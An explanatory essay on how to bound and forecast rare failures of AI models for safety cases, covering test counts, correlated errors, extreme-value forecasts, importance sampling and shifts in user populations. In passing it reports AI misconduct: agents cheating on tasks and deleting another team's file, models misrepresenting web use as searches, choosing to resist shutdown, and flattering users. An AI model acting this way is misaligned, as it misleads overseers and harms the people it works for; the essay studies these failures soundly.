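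If a developer instead relies on its earlier models, even a good record gives limited support for the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* previous products met their safety target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of missing its target, assuming it resembles the old ones.

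Until recently, researchers mostly had to solve the worst-case problem separately for each kind of claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the chance that the next *m* demands will be failure-free, including when the software has already failed some tests. Its examples also show that a cautious assessment requires many tests when there is no strong prior evidence. Under a flat prior, which treats all failure rates between zero and one as equally likely, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tests for a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will be failure-free. If the assessor can specify only a few facts about the prior, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. With some weak priors, no number of successes is enough after a single failure.

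### When the tests are not independent

All these test counts assume that each test is an independent chance for the software to fail. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment far too optimistic.

Besides the failure rate, the model includes the probability that a failure follows another failure. If that probability is 100%, every test has the same result as the first, so later tests add no information. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

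Few assessors would believe in such extreme dependence, but a small suspicion of it is enough to change the result. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. At first, clean tests raise this assessor's confidence almost as fast as they would if the assessor were certain the tests were independent. Confidence then grows more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero, even though the software never fails, because a very long clean run makes it more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the grader is missing failures.

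The fall to zero is a worst case and depends on what the assessor believes at the start. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that it doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software may be completely free of faults. By their formula, if an assessor thinks this is 70% likely and correlation is 5% likely, their confidence would level off at about 93%. Assuming that the software may be faultless may suit a simple reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao don't think it suits self-driving cars, because nobody can expect their machine-learning software to be faultless, and it surely doesn't suit chatbots either. They also find that a few failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, which makes sense if the failures show that the tests can catch problems.

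AI testing can easily create this problem. A developer might write 300 questions about drug doses and have a model rephrase each one 1,000 times. If the chatbot being tested always gets every version of a question right or every version wrong, the 300,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300. If it passes them all, the rule of three supports a failure rate below one in 100, rather than one in 100,000.

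### The same average, a different worst day

Whether failures are independent also matters after release. Suppose a million copies of a model each do one task a day. In one case, each copy has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failing each day. In the other, all the copies share a fault triggered by a condition that occurs on one day in 10,000.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
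| Expected failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Failures on a typical day | About 100 | 0 |
| Failures on the worst possible or likely day in ten years | About 140 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a failure | Practically zero | 69% |

The expected number of failures, *np*, is 100 in both cases. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ only when the faults are independent. A developer who used that formula for the shared fault would expect a failure every day, when there is actually a 69% chance of none in ten years. Assuming independence when a fault is shared therefore leads a developer to overestimate the chance that anything will go wrong and greatly underestimate how bad it could be.

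A hospital system that can handle 140 errors a day may not be able to handle a million. Testing all the copies for a day before release wouldn't help much, because a million copies that share a fault and meet the same conditions amount to one test.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. If the same number of crashes had been spread evenly over ten years, there would have been about 2,300 a day worldwide, and few people would have noticed.

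CrowdStrike found that its software had tried to read a 21st input value when it had received only 20. Earlier tests and files had used a setting that accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it and none of them could reveal the error. A single update can also change an AI model's behaviour for all its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered people excessively.

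### Would several different models help?

Engineers often protect against shared faults by adding a second system of a different design. Salako and Zhao give the targets at Sizewell B as one failure in 1,000 demands for the software and one in 10,000 for the hardware backup. Multiplying them gives one in ten million, the figure Littlewood and Strigini report for the protection system. The multiplication is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail on demands where the software fails than on other demands.

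It is hard to show that two or more pieces of software fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) imagine three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each output once a second. Each program fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To find the actual chance, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, but joint failures this rare are as hard to measure as the failures of one very reliable program.

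Experiments from the 1980s suggested that using several separately written programs makes a system more reliable, but much less than if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great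 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

These results make it a poor default to assume that two models' errors are independent, though they come largely from benchmark questions and so don't give the rate at which two models would make the same dangerous mistake in use. A developer who uses a second model to check the first, or to grade its safety tests, needs to measure how often both go wrong on the same question, because the estimate from multiplying their separate error rates may be much too low.

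## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from small tests?

The test counts in the previous section treat every answer as a pass or a fail, which hides the fact that some refusals are much closer to failure than others. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply with the same request once in a billion tries, or once in 50. A developer who knew that rate for every test query would know how close the model had come to failing, even if it never failed in the test.

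Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that asking it once draws a given behaviour from the model. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict how high they will go among far more queries.

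### From near misses to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Draw *m* test queries from the same stream as the real ones.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query for one behaviour.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so a straight line through the scores can never lead to a probability above one.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the survival probability *S*, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. For the *i*-th highest score, a standard estimate is *i*/(*m* + 1).
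5. Fit the line log *S* = *a*ψ + *b* to these ten points.
6. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in a million, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the other eight points lie on a straight line between them. With natural logarithms, the two scores (ψ) are −2.63 and −2.91, and the fitted line is log *S* = −8.0ψ − 27.9. About one query in 100 reaches the tenth-highest score, and about one in 1,000 reaches the highest. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore adds 0.29 to the highest score.

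| Queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed every time, and the developer could not have predicted the last row from those results.

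The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Just as averages of many random numbers tend towards a bell curve, the highest of many random numbers tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the survival probability is almost a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way. They compare this to how a language model's errors shrink as its training grows, but their main evidence for the assumption is that the forecasts often worked.

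They use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. It matters most if someone who finds the worst query can repeat it.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million would draw the behaviour more than 1% of the time.
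- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the queries.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the test sets to forecast the worst-query risk in the deployment sets. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

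The log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and estimates the extremes from that curve, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast.

| | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
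| Average error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line's forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very wrong. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

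Most of these results also concern the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. That probability is easy to compute, but a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sent each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a keyword indicating harmful information. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for simply using the highest probability in the test. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

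The method also did well at forecasting how often different instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. That experiment used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in an open-ended task.

### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

Asking a query 100 times will rarely reveal an elicitation probability of one in a million. If a model is well behaved, most of the ten highest estimates may be zero, which makes it impossible to fit a line to them. More sampling takes a lot of compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% takes about ten million runs.

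In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a very small language model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running about four billion inputs. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, usually too few for the token to appear even once under plain sampling.

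Importance sampling, which draws more heavily on cases that are likely to fail and then corrects for the oversampling, was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and estimating the probability of failure from its tail. This was less accurate, though still better than plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding an example of the failure first.

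Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers from chat models. They adjust a model's internal activity to make a deliberately less safe version of it, collect *k* answers to a query from that version, and have another model judge which are harmful. They then estimate the original model's elicitation probability as

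(1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful answers *x*, of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives exactly the answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered one does.

For example, suppose 250 out of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000. If the developer had taken 500 answers from the original model, it would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failures.

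The altered model has to stay fairly close to the original. If it mostly gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, nearly all the weights are tiny and a few unusual answers determine the result. Angell and colleagues tune the alteration to avoid this. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also show how much a single answer can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. For each request, they first took one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

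| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is an increase from about five requests to about 230. A developer who compared it with Qwen2.5-7B on greedy answers would have found no difference. These are fairly small models that anyone can download, so the percentages are a poor guide to a large commercial system with extra safeguards. Still, the gap between the columns is a good reason to distrust any safety test in which the model answers each question only once.

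Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording often moved the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request to Phi-4, the probability went from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed such differences. When they put 100 of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times each, 11% of the originals drew a harmful answer, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to an exact wording, and a test with one wording per topic can miss the dangerous ones.

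Angell and colleagues suggest using more precise elicitation probabilities in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, as does *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The method of Angell and colleagues needs the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside reviewer usually doesn't. It also depends on the judge, and they have tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

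In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's answers to estimate the probability of behaviours such as extremely long replies. They do this with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they generate their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary. A safety case needs an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment, and they caution that their results are not such estimates but reference measures for comparing models.

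### Where the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues never forecast failures for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, because they had to run the larger set to check the forecast. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that would only slightly lengthen the line on their graph. That may be right, but nobody has checked it. Within the range they checked, a test of 1,000 queries can forecast failures across a million, which ChatGPT receives in about 22 seconds at four billion messages a day. To cover a year of that traffic within the same range, a developer would need about 1.5 billion test queries.

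Narrowing the claim to one kind of query greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If one message in 100,000 asks about dangerous chemicals, there are about 15 million such messages in the year, and 15,000 test queries of that kind would be enough to stay within the range.

Angell and colleagues also made predictions about unseen queries, but these add very little evidence. They used 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst elicitation probability in the other 70%, a set only slightly more than twice as large. They describe the split as random, so almost every original request would have had rewordings in both parts.

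Using only the ten highest values makes the forecast sensitive to chance. In the worked example, suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability had been one in ten million instead of one in 100 million, with the points between still on a straight line. The forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from one in 2,400 to one in 26,000. If the tenth-highest probability had been one in a billion, the forecast would rise to one in 460. A lower tenth value raises the forecast because it makes the probabilities seem to climb faster.

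Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model did worst, the forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

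Forty-four prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, so this is a harsh test. But using more prompts did not steadily reduce the error. In another experiment with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst case among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. For one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000, so a developer couldn't have corrected the forecasts by adding a fixed margin.

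They trace the errors to three sources. The first is luck in which queries end up in the test. The second is that the tail may curve, so a line fitted to its near end gives wrong forecasts further out. The third, and the most worrying for a safety case, is that the test may contain no example of a rare but dangerous kind of query. If such queries make up one in 10,000, then 100,000 real queries will contain about ten, but a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores in the test would then all come from other kinds of query.

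There is some evidence that failures cluster like this. Kim and colleagues gave models thousands of versions of the same simple maths problems with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. Testers who know where failures cluster can use fewer runs, and Kim and colleagues cut the number by a factor of up to 156 this way. But clustering makes a forecast from a small random test less reliable, because the test might not include the troublesome value.

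Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its highest risk scores fall closer to the line. In a small model, this cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts to about a third while changing the model only slightly. They warn that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. In some of their earlier runs, the forecasts improved but the models stopped giving usable replies.

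All these forecasts also require the test queries and the real ones to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from one pool, so they did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Their simulated attackers never changed tactics after a refusal, although real attackers do.

### A forecast checked against real traffic

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test a different kind of forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then compare the results with the same count on real conversations after the model's release.

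In an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough.

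Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. But for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it gave the better forecast in eight of 11 cases.

This is much better evidence about ordinary misbehaviour than a forecast checked only on synthetic queries. But it counts failures directly, without extrapolating, so it doesn't cover the rarest ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. A developer could measure elicitation probabilities on the simulated conversations and fit a line to the highest ones, but none of these papers tests that combination.

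### What a safety case can claim

A developer could reasonably write something like: "Among the first million requests about dangerous chemicals, from people like those in our trial, we expect the highest elicitation probability of any single request to be about one in 340. In published tests, forecasts of this kind were within a factor of ten about three quarters of the time." To define the forecast's scope, the developer would have to name the behaviour, the model version, the sampling settings, the judge and the source of the test queries.

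The straight-line forecast gives a best estimate with no stated confidence, so the developer could not use it to claim an upper limit on failures. The rule of three does give an upper limit at a stated confidence. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

This matters most when the objective is very strict. As with the Sizewell software, even a 1% chance that the estimate is badly wrong can outweigh the estimate itself. A method that is sometimes wrong by a factor of 1,000 cannot by itself support a claim of one in ten million, however low its forecast is.

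An alarming forecast is more useful than a reassuring one. Suppose the developer in the worked example cannot accept a worst-query risk anywhere near one in 340. The forecast, made from a test in which the model never failed, is then a defeater for the claim that the model is ready for a million queries. It would still be a defeater if the true risk were ten times lower, provided that risk was also unacceptable.

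Each forecast also applies to a particular number of queries, so a safety case that relies on one should expire when use passes that number. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release and forecasting how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. This would take less computation than it might seem, because only the highest elicitation probabilities matter and the developer can stop sampling early on queries that look harmless. Within the range that Jones and colleagues tested, 1,000 queries from before release support forecasts up to a million queries, and refitting the line to the first million real queries would extend the forecasts to a billion.

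## What happens to test evidence when the users change?

The rule of three and the straight-line forecast both require the test profile to match the operational profile, which changes when new users arrive.

Suppose demands fall into *m* classes. Class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of use and fails at a rate *q*ᵢ. The overall failure rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by their shares:

*Q* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*q*ₘ

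Imagine a symptom checker that gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 questions about adults and one in 1,000 questions about babies. If 5% of its questions are about babies, the overall rate is about six in 100,000. A chain of maternity clinics then recommends it to new parents, and the share of questions about babies rises to 40%. The overall rate is now about 41 in 100,000, nearly seven times as high, although the model hasn't changed.

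The rate can also fall if the newcomers ask easier questions. But a developer whose model passed every test doesn't know the rate for each class. It knows only that the model passed on the old mix of questions, and it needs to know how much evidence that result still provides under the new mix.

### What a clean record is still worth

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) answers this question for nuclear protection systems, where each class of demand is a type of plant incident that should shut the reactor down.

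Suppose the software passes *n*ᵢ tests in each class without a failure. If the class failure rates were *q*₁ to *q*ₘ, the chance of this would be roughly e to the power −(*n*₁*q*₁ + … + *n*ₘ*q*ₘ). As with the rule of three, the assessor rules out any rates that would have given the clean record a probability below α. That leaves the rates for which

*n*₁*q*₁ + … + *n*ₘ*q*ₘ ≤ ln(1/α),

where ln(1/α) is about 3 at 95% confidence.

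The assessor then looks for the most harmful rates that fit within this limit. Raising *q*ᵢ uses up the limit in proportion to the number of tests in the class, and raises the overall failure rate in proportion to the class's share of use. In the worst case, all the failures are therefore in the class with the most use per test, which gives

*Q* ≤ max(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the test profile matches the operational profile, *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ equals 1/*N* in every class, where *N* is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by *S*, the largest ratio of any class's share of use to its share of the tests. In effect, only *N*/*S* of the tests are still relevant.

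Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests, which support a failure rate of about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Then class 3 grows by ten percentage points at the expense of class 5:

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | New share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
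| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

The formula gives a 51-fold rise in the bound, to about 5%, so the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 59 would. An exact calculation gives a 40-fold rise, to 4%. The formula is conservative, and it overstates the bound most when the worst class has very few tests.

Nobody has seen the software fail in class 3 or anywhere else. The bound rises because six tests without a failure in class 3 can't rule out a 39% failure rate there. That uncertainty hardly mattered when the class made up one demand in 500.

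Engineers can fix this with relatively few extra tests. If they know that class 3 may grow by ten points, they can add 300 tests there, 10% of the original total, to keep the bound at one in 1,000 if that happens. But if class 1 gained the ten points instead, the bound would rise about 2.3-fold, the worst case under this plan. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in all, preserves the original bound as long as no class gains more than ten points.

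An earlier paper, Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), looks for tests that would remain valid for any users. It assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. If a program has two branches of equal length and engineers test both equally, the average bound stays the same even if users then run only one branch. If engineers run 99% of the tests through one branch and users then run both equally, the bound rises 17-fold. This approach doesn't carry over to language models, which run the same code for every question. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is to spread its tests over the kinds of question people might ask.

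Bishop also shows reliability data for a commercial remote-controlled switch, which suddenly became less reliable early in its life. He suggests the switch may have been moving from field trials to full use at the time.

### The pharmacy's new customers

Suppose 300 of the pharmacy chain's 300,000 test questions were in Spanish. In the app for customers, adults writing in Spanish ask 10% of the questions. The share in Spanish has grown a hundredfold, so the bound rises from one dangerous answer in 100,000 to one in 1,000. At 50 million questions a year, the chain can no longer rule out 50,000 dangerous answers a year.

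The app also attracts teenagers asking about their own medicines, who make up 2% of use. The chain has no tests for them, so the formula would divide by zero. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the worst case is that every answer to a teenager is dangerous. The overall bound therefore can't fall below 2%, or a million dangerous answers a year, however many more clean tests the chain runs on adults.

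The chatbot probably wouldn't fail every teenager. The chain could add a new claim to the safety case that teenagers' questions are much like everyone else's, and it might well be right, but the 300,000 tests provide no evidence for that claim.

Even 300 tests on teenagers' questions without a failure would cut the most that group could add to the overall failure rate from 2% to 0.02%. To restore the original bound, the chain needs to test each group in proportion to its share of the old total, which means 6,000 tests for teenagers and 30,000 in Spanish. It already has 300 in Spanish, so it needs 35,700 more tests in all, or 12% of the number it ran the first time.

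The extra testing is modest because the chain knows who its users will be. Bishop and Povyakalo also consider an assessor who knows only the largest share that any class could reach. If the chain had 50 classes and knew only that none would exceed 20% of use, every class would need 60,000 clean tests, for a total of three million, ten times the original number.

### Do failure rates differ between groups?

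These bounds describe the worst case. They would matter much less in practice if models failed at about the same rate for everyone, but tests in several languages suggest that only some models do.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests in English and in translation. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English requests, but to 35 of the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. These counts exclude requests for song lyrics, because the model can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics even when it doesn't refuse.

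Newer and larger models vary in how well their safety scores hold up across languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. The perfect scores are encouraging, but a few thousand prompts are too few to detect a rise in the failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000.

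A developer also can't assume that English is the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Of these, 22 configurations were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. The gap between languages can also depend on the type of harm. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test of two open models by government AI safety bodies, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and stronger against copyright violations.

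A developer who opens a product to a new language therefore can't predict from the English results whether its failure rate will rise or fall, and has to test it in that language.

### Choosing the classes

The scale factor depends on how the developer divides up the questions. Suppose the pharmacy chain had put all languages other than English into one class, with 3,000 tests. If that class grew from 1% of the tests to 10% of use, the scale factor would be ten, compared with 100 for Spanish alone. The evidence about Spanish would be no better, because the lower factor would depend on assuming that Spanish questions fail as often as Polish ones.

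Smaller classes don't solve the problem either. If the chain kept subdividing, it would eventually reach classes like Spanish-speaking pensioners with kidney disease who ask about painkillers, and most of these would have no tests. At some point it has to argue that the questions in a class are similar enough to share a failure rate. That is hard to argue for language models, because their answers can change greatly when someone rewords a request.

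The tests within each class also have to resemble what its members ask. Translating English questions into Spanish may not be enough, because a Spanish-speaking customer might use a local brand name or mix the two languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which safety filters designed around English became much less accurate when the prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

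The hardest problem is a class that nobody has thought of. The chain can't use the formula to spot a problem with teenagers if its list of classes doesn't include them. As a partial safeguard, somebody can read a random sample of real questions and record what share fit no class on the list. If that share grows, the list is out of date. The share also shows roughly how much of the product's use no test covers.

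### Reweighting, and averages that nobody weighted

When tests do turn up failures, the developer can estimate the failure rate in each class and recalculate the overall rate with the new shares, which statisticians call reweighting. In the Llama example, the model failed on none of the English requests and 9.3% of those in other languages. Based on the same 450 answers, the estimated failure rate on these harmful requests would be zero if everyone wrote in English, 1.9% if a fifth of requests came in the other languages, and 7.8% if all six languages were equally common.

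Reweighting can't add information about a class with few tests, and it magnifies the effect of chance on their results. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a single failure in class 3 would add 0.03 percentage points to the estimated failure rate before reweighting and 1.7 points after.

The developer also needs logs detailed enough to identify which class each real question belongs to. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a log for self-driving cars that tags each decision with the software version and the driving conditions, down to the speed band. An assessor can then pick out the record for, say, dry city streets by day. They also show that if a log records that a safety monitor failed, but not whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real hazard, even an assessor who tries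 to use the data cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A chatbot's log would need details such as language and age group, which many users would prefer a company not to record.

Published safety benchmarks are averages too, and their weights rarely reflect actual use. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

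Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by its average over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer choosing an agent has good reason to take these large differences seriously. But GPT-6.2 Astra's score doesn't mean it will cheat on eight of every 1,000 tasks its users give it.

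A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. If that scenario made up one task in 10,000 in real use, the model would cheat on 0.01% of tasks. A company that used the model only for such tasks would see it cheat every time. Estimating the cheating rate for a particular group of users requires the result for each scenario and the share of that group's tasks that resemble it. Even then, the estimate would cover only tasks that resemble one of the 25 scenarios.

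Other test designers have had the same difficulty. Anthropic researchers who searched for misbehaviour in several models cautioned that differences in the rates might partly reflect which versions of a scenario they happened to find. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. One of the most striking cases came from a task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. Testing a model cannot show how often real users set impossible tasks, because that depends on the users.

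### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can avoid choosing which kinds of question to test and how to weight them by testing on a random sample of what its users have already asked. The sample reflects how often users ask each kind of question, and it includes kinds that nobody thought to list. OpenAI does this in its deployment simulation, where an unreleased model writes the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the predicted failure rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

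Natural proportions matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an older OpenAI test that also used real conversations, but only ones in which earlier models had misbehaved. For types of banned content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The older test was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

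Tests built from failures are still useful for improving a model. OpenAI paused use of a long-running model after it took unwanted actions inside the company, and turned the failures into tests. It found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. But such tests include only situations that have already gone wrong, so they are a poor measure of how often things will go wrong for the average user.

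Williams and colleagues also separated the errors caused by changes in the conversations from those caused by an imperfect copy of ChatGPT's software. With a perfect copy, the GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. So the mix of conversations changed little enough between two neighbouring releases for old questions to remain a good guide.

That is reassuring about gradual change in one product, but the sample came from a limited population. It excluded business accounts, programmers using OpenAI's developer interface, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If a safety case covered business customers, this sample would provide no test evidence about them. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

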